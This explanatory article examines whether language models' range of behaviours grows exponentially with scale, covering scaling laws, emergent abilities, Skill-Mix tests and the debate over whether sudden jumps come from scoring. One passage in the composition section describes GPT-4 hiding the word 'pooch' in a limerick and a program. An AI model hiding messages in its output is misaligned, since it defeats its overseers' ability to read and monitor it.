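# Whether the behavioural complexity of language models is growing faster, and how to measure it

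## What do "behavioural complexity" and "acceleration" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It can write an essay, a translation or a working program by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Newer and larger models do more kinds of things than their predecessors, including things nobody designed them to do. Some observers think this range grows almost exponentially as models get larger. Others think progress is speeding up. Neither claim implies the other, and both depend on words that people in the field use in several senses, especially "complexity" and "acceleration".

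### Models, scale and tests

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reported that models at that time typically had 100 million to 500 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens of text. "Scale" means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computing power ("compute"), which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

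After pre-training, developers post-train the model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs they want. Since about 2024 they have used this stage to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it meets the grinder and sits dry until it drowns. An ordinary system answered "sugar cube" and justified it. A reasoning system considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning systems do better with more compute at the time of use, so a model's size alone no longer determines how well it performs.

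Researchers mostly track this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. By late 2025 leading models scored above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and above 90% on MMLU, which covers undergraduate subjects from chemistry to law. Once every good model is near the maximum score, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

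### Behaviour, capability and score

A benchmark score measures a model's success, not what the model did to achieve it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) builds an argument on this gap. This section starts from its definition of a behaviour as a regularity in what a model outputs, whether or not anyone counts it as good. Repeating the same phrase in a loop is a behaviour, and so is copying names from an article into a summary of it.

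They also give the idea a mathematical form. A model *M* takes an input *x* and a source of randomness *r* and produces an output. A behaviour *B* is a rule that takes the same input and predicts some feature of the output, for example whether the text will end in a repetition loop. The rule is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce:

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

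Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the output before applying the rule minus what remains afterwards. Taken alone, this measure has an awkward winner. For a model that ignores randomness, the most informative "behaviour" is a complete copy of the model, which explains nothing. So Holtzman and colleagues charge for length as well and look for the rule that minimises

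|C(B)| + α · H(M(X,R) | B(X))

where |C(B)| is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down and α sets how much a bit of remaining uncertainty costs. A good behaviour is short to state and predicts a lot. The formula does not settle how many behaviours a model has, though. With a larger α, longer and more detailed rules become worthwhile, and a different choice of inputs changes which rules pay their way.

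They argue that benchmarks measure performance but rarely reveal new behaviour. The best example is prompting. Writers on the internet often put "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary, and researchers found that adding it after an article made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a summary. The researchers found this by reading what GPT-2 wrote, and only then tested it on benchmarks. Benchmark scores can hint at where to look, such as when a model does oddly well on one task and badly on a related one, but someone still has to read the model's output to find the behaviour.

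A score also doesn't describe the behaviour behind it. They compare this to a bicycle, whose gears no one could reconstruct from performance data alone. They also cite SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Systems that read only the second sentence turned out to be able to solve it, so high scores were not evidence that a system had compared the two. Their position paper argues from cases like these and doesn't count how researchers discovered each known behaviour, so "rarely" is a judgement. They accept that benchmarks remain the best way to compare models from different laboratories.

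A capability is something a model can do successfully when properly prompted and equipped. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over many similar questions and prompt wordings, stays well above a baseline even when the questions or wordings change slightly. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention in the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A test that uses a single prompt can therefore miss something the model can do. A single wrong answer is also poor evidence about capability, because it may result from ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misreads the reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists such causes and treats only a stable pattern across a group of similar questions as a capability. Chang and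 Bergen had similarly found that average performance on broad benchmarks was fairly consistent for models of a given size and design, while responses to particular inputs were not.

A capability is a behaviour with a standard of success, and a benchmark score estimates it under one set of conditions. That estimate may not hold under other conditions. In a November 2026 report, listed in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its combined index of benchmarks.

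### Range, composition and difficulty

"Behavioural complexity" has no agreed definition, and people who use the phrase, or something like it, may have any of three quantities in mind.

One meaning of behavioural complexity is behavioural range, the number of distinct kinds of behaviour a model can show. Most people seem to mean this when they say that models do more and more things. It is also the hardest meaning to measure, because counting kinds of behaviour requires a list of them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities exists. For example, the same model's ability to translate between a hundred languages could count as one behaviour or as 9,900, one for each ordered pair of languages.

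Another is composition, the number of skills that a single behaviour combines. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a model that can hide a secret message in its text while doing some other task. Their examples are a limerick and a short computer program, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and both concealing the word "pooch". They argue that a dedicated benchmark for hidden messages would miss the point, because what matters is how the behaviour combines with every task that researchers already test. Such combinations can make range seem to grow very quickly. If ten behaviours combine freely with a hundred tasks, there are a thousand pairings, and an eleventh behaviour adds a hundred more. But skills may not combine so freely, since the GPT-4 examples needed a good deal of human selection. In 2023 at least, having both skills did not guarantee that a model could combine them.

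Complexity can also mean the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way when it reports that the "complexity" of software tasks that AI agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months, as measured by the time a human professional needs for the task. A model that moves from half-hour programming jobs to four-hour ones has become much more capable, but it may still be doing one kind of task. Learning fifty new languages at a beginner's level would widen its range without enabling it to do harder tasks.

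The "complex systems" of Holtzman and colleagues' title are something else again. In that phrase, "complex" describes a system whose many interacting parts together produce patterns that are hard to predict from the parts, as waves are hard to predict from a water molecule. It is a claim about where behaviour comes from, with no implication about how much of it there is. (Their "emergent" behaviours are likewise wider than the emergent abilities of the scaling literature, which are abilities that tests find absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.)

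### Growth and acceleration

Suppose that one of these quantities has a usable measure. It can then grow in several ways. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so it has a constant doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *T*, a quantity that starts at *x*₀ reaches

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

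after time *t*. "Exponential" is therefore a statement about the shape of the growth. Savings at one per cent interest grow exponentially, and slowly.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Faster-than-exponential growth curves upward on this scale because its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so such a trend has to break before the 70 months are up.

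A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, because a year holds 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, and 2 to the power of 1.7 is about 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year holds about 3.3 doublings, and the quantity grows about tenfold. The table shows three versions of the quantity, each starting at 1.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
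| 7 months throughout | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 3.6 months throughout | 10.1 | 102 |
| 7 months in the first year, 3.6 in the second | 3.3 | 33 |

The top two rows both show exponential growth, so neither accelerates on a logarithmic scale, even though their totals differ after two years. Only the bottom row accelerates, when its doubling time drops. Growth is then exponential again at a higher rate, so a single speed-up like this is not evidence that more will follow.

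On an ordinary scale, however, the top row appears to accelerate, gaining 2.3 in its first year and 7.5 in its second. A claim that progress is accelerating therefore needs to specify the scale, including when the claim is about language models. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year. They also fitted a formula that converts the index into the length of task a model can finish. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that task length grows about 7.6-fold a year, so the same progress is linear in the index and exponential in task length.

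### What size adds and what a year adds

The claim about range concerns growth with scale, whereas the calculations above concern growth over time. Whether growth with scale is exponential depends on how scale is measured. Researchers usually plot scale in multiples, so that each step along the axis is, say, ten times more compute. A count of behaviours that doubled at every such step would look exponential on that chart. As a function of compute itself, the count would follow a power law, growing roughly as compute to the power 0.3, which is far slower than an exponential.

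If this doubling rule held and compute grew fivefold a year, the count would double about every 17 months. If developers then ran short of money or chips and compute only doubled each year, the count would take about 40 months to double. Growth over time would slow sharply, even though the relation between scale and behaviour had not changed. Conversely, better training methods can increase what models do from year to year while their size stays the same.

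Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. On the index of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. That gap equals about a year of progress at the frontier (the best result by any model to date). A line through those two models alone would show capability falling as compute rises. Epoch AI attributes the result to new post-training techniques for reasoning, which it roughly estimates let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scores 2.51 on the index against 1.60 for GPT-4.

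One way to keep the two kinds of growth apart is to write capability as *C(s, t)*, where *s* is the logarithm of training compute and *t* is the date, standing for the methods that developers have by then. The change from one year to the next has two parts:

dC/dt = (∂C/∂s) · (ds/dt) + ∂C/∂t

The first product is the gain from extra compute, which equals the gain per step of scale times the number of steps taken that year. The last term is the gain from better methods at a fixed scale. A yearly trend gives only the sum of the two, and a comparison of small and large models from the same year gives only ∂C/∂s.

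Estimates of the methods term, usually expressed as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of two to six a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from three to sixty. The term is hard to estimate partly because the two terms are not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer used in today's models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both depends on how much compute a developer uses. Because compute in notable models was growing about fourfold a year, gains from scale appeared in the records as gains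 over time. To separate the effects of scale and time, researchers need models of different sizes built with the same methods, or models of the same size from different years.

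## Does the number of things a model can do grow exponentially with its size?

The idea that behavioural range grows almost exponentially with scale is an informal remark that no research paper seems to have argued for. The nearest published claims are weaker or about something else. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with a widely read blog on AI, has written that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months, but this describes growth over time, not with scale. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that important behaviours tend to appear unpredictably as developers invest more, but gives no rate. It cites BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 tasks written by many contributors. As models grew, performance improved gradually on some tasks and abruptly on others, while on the rest it stayed level, got worse or fluctuated. *Foundational Challenges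 in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also calls the effects of scale on capabilities poorly characterised. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, but they often can't predict what it will be able to do.

### The list of 137 abilities

The best-known evidence that scale brings new abilities is the list that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compiled in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some amount of training compute, and then did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences,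 and its developers suspected that a feature of its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters, without changing that feature.

In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) counts 137 of these abilities in an appendix to the paper. McKenzie adds that other works cited the paper more than 5,500 times within four years.

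Researchers disagree about whether the jumps were real or came from how the tests were scored, but the list couldn't give a growth rate even if every jump was real. The paper's main text has a shorter table, with 22 entries that state the training compute at which an ability appeared. Grouping those entries by compute shows the problem.

| Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Abilities first seen | Running total |
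|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | 6 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 15 | 21 |
| Above 10²⁴ | 1 | 22 |

The apparent rapid growth up to 10²⁴ training FLOPs, and the apparent halt after it, both result from which models existed. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla all fall between 10²³ and 10²⁴, so researchers could find abilities in that range, and PaLM supplied the only entry above it. The 22 entries also represent fewer than 22 separate behaviours. MMLU takes up three rows, because different groups tested different models on different numbers of topics, and addition takes up another three.

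The longer list has the same problem. It can contain only tasks that somebody chose to test, so if the contributors to BIG-Bench had written twice as many, the count might have doubled with no change in the models. The count must also stop growing once models can do every task in the collection. Wei and colleagues did not claim a growth rate. They wrote that the full range of tasks models could perform was probably unknown, and warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. For example, Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it began to do the same arithmetic.

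### Why combinations could grow so fast

A better case for near-exponential growth comes from combining skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to show how a model's prediction error falls as it grows. Theirs comes from the Chinchilla models:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

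Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The other two terms are the excess loss, which falls by a factor of about two when *N* and *D* both grow tenfold (10^0.28 is 1.9).

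A small change in total loss can therefore hide a large change in understanding. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that gives the two readings even odds has a loss of one bit on that question, all of it excess loss.

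Arora and Goyal then assume that understanding a passage takes a random handful of skills from a long list. Winograd's sentence takes pronoun resolution, a grasp of "because" and some knowledge of demonstrations. Suppose every passage needs *m* skills and the model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of passages. Nobody knows which passages those are, but since the skills are scattered at random, the mistakes can't pile up on too many skills at once. At least a fraction 1 − α of the skills go wrong in at most βθ of the passages that need them, provided that

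H(θ) < m · θ · KL(βα ‖ α)

where H(θ) is the entropy of an event with probability θ, and KL (the relative entropy) measures how far apart two probabilities are. With eight skills to a passage and mistakes on 10% of passages, this works out as a guarantee that at least 80% of skills fail in no more than about 31% of their passages. If mistakes drop to 5% of passages, the 31% becomes about 17%.

The argument extends to combinations of skills if we join the better model's passages in twos. Since 5% of the single passages contain a mistake, at most 10% of the double passages do, and each double passage draws on sixteen skills, or eight random pairs. The earlier calculation then applies with pairs in place of single skills, so the better model has the same 31% guarantee for pairs that the weaker one had for single skills. Halving the excess loss doubles *k*, the number of skills the model can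 combine at a given standard. One tenfold increase in parameters and data takes the model from single skills to pairs, and another takes it to sets of four. These are lower bounds, so real models could do better.

Suppose there are 1,000 basic skills, and the starting model handles them one at a time.

| Parameters and data, as a multiple of the start | *k* | Possible sets of *k* skills |
|---|---|---|
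| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 499,500 |
| 100 | 4 | 41 billion |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 16 | 4.2 × 10³⁴ |

The count grows faster than a power law, which would multiply it by the same factor at every step. Here the factor is about 500 at the first step, 83,000 at the second and 580 million at the third. But the count grows much more slowly than an exponential, which would increase the number of digits about tenfold at each step. In the table, the number of digits roughly doubles.

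The general formula shows the same thing. Doubling with every tenfold increase in scale *s* again means growth as roughly the 0.3 power, here of *k*. As long as *k* is far below the number of skills *n*,

number of sets ≈ exp(k · (ln(n/k) + 1)), with k = k₀ · s^0.3

The exponent grows roughly as the 0.3 power of *s*, which makes the growth a stretched exponential. In a power law, the exponent would grow only as the logarithm of *s*, and in a true exponential it would grow as *s* itself. A stretched exponential is probably the best interpretation of "almost exponentially". On a chart with a logarithmic axis for scale, it would even look faster than exponential.

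"Scale" in this argument means parameters and data growing together. Training compute is roughly proportional to their product, so *k* grows only as the 0.15 power of compute, and each doubling of *k* requires about a hundred times as much compute.

Arora and Goyal's argument assumes that a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about a passage closely track its excess loss. It also assumes that skills mix at random, though in real text this is surely only roughly true. The guarantee covers understanding passages like those in the training data, but not writing text. It applies only to sets of skills no larger than the number a passage needs, so if no passage draws on more than eight skills, the theory makes no prediction for sets of sixteen. The theory also can't predict how fast the loss falls within one field, such as mathematics or law.

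It does explain how a model could handle combinations of skills that it never saw in training. In the paper's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at 10,000 individual skills. A correspondingly larger model trained on a thousand times more data would be proficient in most sets of eight of those skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets and only 10¹³ tokens in the larger corpus, so the larger model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

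### Testing combinations with Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned this idea into a test. They chose 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each question combines *k* skills and one topic, all picked at random. The model must write a text about the topic that uses all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. In one case, the topic was duelling and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, and who would blame any defeat on the uneven battlefield. When the researchers tried six four-skill questions themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

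A second model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for topic, coherence and length. For most models, the researchers drew 100 random combinations at each *k* and kept the best of three attempts at each. The table gives the share of combinations that earned full marks with GPT-4 as grader.

| Model | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
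| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Larger models can combine more skills, as the theory predicts, but the results don't establish how fast that number grows. The Llama-2 models, made by Meta, are the best comparison because they share their training data and methods. Yu and colleagues found that scores drop off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the other two. A tenfold rise in parameters therefore took *k* from two to three. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a doubling only if the training data also grows tenfold, but three whole numbers can't test a growth law. The 13-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion one at three skills, apparently because it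 tended to name the skill it was supposed to illustrate. When the graders gave no credit for that, both scored 1%. Size was an even poorer guide across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Xwin-LM, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama-2.

The value of *k* also depends on the grader. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 graded instead of GPT-4, its own score at two skills rose from 28% to 90%, and most models could combine one or two more skills before their scores dropped. Yu and colleagues judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader after checking samples by hand. Human grading was not a definitive standard either, since five researchers in the field disagreed with one another more than their average disagreed with GPT-4.

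This makes it hard to convert *k* into a number of abilities. There are about 79 million ways to choose five of the 101 skills, so GPT-3.5's score of 4% at five skills would translate to about 3 million sets. Its much better score of 53% on pairs would translate to only about 2,700. The total therefore depends mostly on the largest sets, where the model nearly always fails. Without credit for naming skills, GPT-3.5's score at five drops to zero, which also reduces the estimate of 3 million sets to zero.

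Skill-Mix gives better evidence on whether models make new combinations. Suppose an average skill appears in a fraction *p* of sentences, an average topic in a fraction *q*, and the training corpus has *L* sentences. If skills occur independently, the corpus contains about pᵏ · q · L examples of a given combination of *k* skills and a topic. Yu and colleagues put *p* at no more than 0.0144, *q* at 0.0022 and *L* at 50 billion, which gives at most 0.07 examples for five skills and a topic. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of these combinations in the harshest version of the test, so more than a third of its successes must have been new. For six skills, the corpus has at most 0.001 examples per combination and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been new. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, and they estimated the frequencies from a public corpus because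 OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret. The six-skill result would hold even with a fair amount of error.

Training on examples can also raise *k*. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, had GPT-4 write 13,957 short texts that correctly used one, two or three skills, and trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the model on combinations of other kinds of skill, such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Its success rate rose from 4% to 37% with three skills and from 1% to 9% with four, although no training text had combined four. Training on single-skill texts alone raised the three-skill rate only to 5%. Because the model's size didn't change, this gain comes from better methods, which the earlier split between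 size and time counts under time. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) continues this line of work. The Skill-Mix scores describe models from 2023, so they can't be used to infer the *k* of a 2026 model.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, rather than learning each combination separately. If so, the 41 billion sets of four skills probably don't amount to 41 billion behaviours. The formula of Holtzman and colleagues favours the shortest set of rules that predicts a model's output. A list of 1,000 skills, plus a rule that the model can combine any four, is a short description, and listing all 41 billion combinations would add almost nothing to it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple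 rules explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that several families of open models give to words. The rules are based on how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The remaining few per cent may still include most of what people care about, much as the excess loss is a small part of the total.

### Counting skills one at a time

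Counting separate skills suggests much slower growth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful quanta first. If the *n*th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to n^−(α+1), then a model with *n* quanta has an excess loss proportional to n^−α. This would explain why loss falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities can appear abruptly, because the smooth curve averages over many small jumps.

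The number of quanta a model can learn is limited by its parameters or its data, whichever runs short first. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The exponent for data is slightly lower. A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, and rarer quanta appear in fewer passages, so the number it can learn from *D* examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models. At that value, ten times more data yields about 8.4 times as many quanta.

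They first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed the expected power law. Testing the theory on real language was harder. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by which adjustments to the model's parameters would affect the prediction. Many of the groups had a recognisable theme, such as counting upwards. Under the theory, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

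The quantization model assumes that everything a language model learns comes in discrete units, called quanta, which the researchers who proposed it call their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than just one. Either most predictions draw on many quanta, or learning is gradual and there are no quanta to count. Later theory gives the idea some support. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) derives a similar order of learning from information theory, with syntax first and then facts, from most to least frequent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model can accurately predict the gain from larger size but usually underestimates the gain from longer training.

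Both growth laws can hold at once, because one counts skills and the other counts combinations of them. With ten times the parameters and data, a model could have nearly ten times as many skills and also combine twice as many at a time. A model that started with 1,000 skills, used one at a time, would then have up to 10,000 skills and 50 million pairs, a hundred times as many pairs as the fixed list of 1,000 allowed. The number of combinations would still grow more slowly than exponentially, since the number of skills enters the exponent only through its logarithm.

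The theories disagree about how fast the excess loss falls, which affects how quickly *k*, the number of skills a model can combine, grows. In Arora and Goyal's theory, the excess loss halves with every tenfold increase in scale. If it fell with the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, halving it would take a roughly 4,000-fold increase, and so would each doubling of *k*. Part of the gap probably arises because the Chinchilla formula subtracts the unpredictability of language before measuring the decline, while a plain power law fitted to the total loss does not. That unpredictability can't be measured from a corpus alone. As Arora and Goyal point out, distinguishing it from a model's errors requires asking people.

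## Are sudden new abilities real, or do they come from the way tests are scored?

As language models grow, their overall prediction error falls smoothly, but their scores on single tasks can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. When Google doubled the size of a program-writing model, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

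As in the quantization model, a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. An abrupt change in a task's score could come from an abrupt change in the model, or from a test that makes gradual improvement look like a jump.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden new abilities usually come from the way tests are scored. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives one point if the whole answer is right and nothing otherwise. If a model has the same independent probability of getting each token of a 20-token answer right, its chance of scoring the point is that probability raised to the 20th power.

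| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the exact-match score rises from about 1% to 36%. The middle column shows no jump for the same models.

To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*. For an answer of *L* tokens, this gives

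accuracy ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. They admit that errors on different tokens aren't really independent, but the formula does produce curves shaped like the published ones.

The GPT-3 figures allow a rough check. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on model size is inversely proportional to the 0.34 power of *N*. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would divide it by about 2.4. By the formula, that would raise accuracy on three-digit addition from 8% to about 35%, whatever the length of the answer, but GPT-3 reached 80%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore seems to explain only part of the jump, and GPT-3 must also have improved at addition much faster than at predicting text in general. This doesn't refute the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, which doesn't depend on a particular exponent, but the smooth fall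 in overall loss can't by itself explain the result.

The researchers tested whether scoring causes the apparent jumps by having GPT-3 models multiply or add pairs of numbers, then scoring the same outputs in two ways. With exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. With token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the models improved steadily. They also wrote more questions, because a short test can miss a low success rate. A model with 1% accuracy would score zero on 50 questions about 60% of the time. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

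"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point only when the right option gets the highest probability. That share would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of those two scores, so a second test is better evidence. The researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice score and switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The jumps disappeared. The researchers could also create jumps by changing the score. Small image-processing networks that improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images reconstructed to within a chosen error.

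Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that emergent abilities are impossible. They wrote that some of the claimed ones appeared to be mirages.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, disputes some of this evidence. The arithmetic curves that look smooth with more test questions are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little room. The survey also objects to the numerical rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The rule divides a model family's total improvement by its typical change in score from one size to the next, and counts a result above 100 as emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

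Performance on some tasks still jumps when models can earn partial credit. The survey lists naming chemical elements, writing words in the phonetic alphabet and translating French into English. The translation evidence is weaker than it looks, because one report used BLEU, which scores a translation by how many of its short runs of words match a reference translation. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

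Partial credit may also reward answers that nobody can use. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Someone who relies on the answer needs all of it to be right. The same is true of a computer program that won't run if one symbol is wrong. For such users, a jump in the exact-match score is a jump in usefulness, even if the model's underlying ability improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best score depends on what people want, and said they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds like these.

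Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in training loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until a model's loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

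This also explains why the size at which an ability appears keeps moving. If η is the threshold loss and the amount of training data is fixed, the ability appears once

N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. More data lowers L∞, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for instance, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, thanks to more and better-filtered text.

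On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous scores. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve that far by becoming less overconfident, without learning which answers are right. LaMDA's smooth Brier curves are therefore not conclusive evidence that its abilities grew smoothly. However, Du and colleagues found that improvement started abruptly and then continued gradually, so the word "jump" overstates the change.

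Loss is a reliable guide to a model's abilities only among models trained on the same data. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained copies of a Llama 2 model further on Basque and other languages, with or without some English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss in the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on benchmarks. The version trained without English had largely lost the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt.

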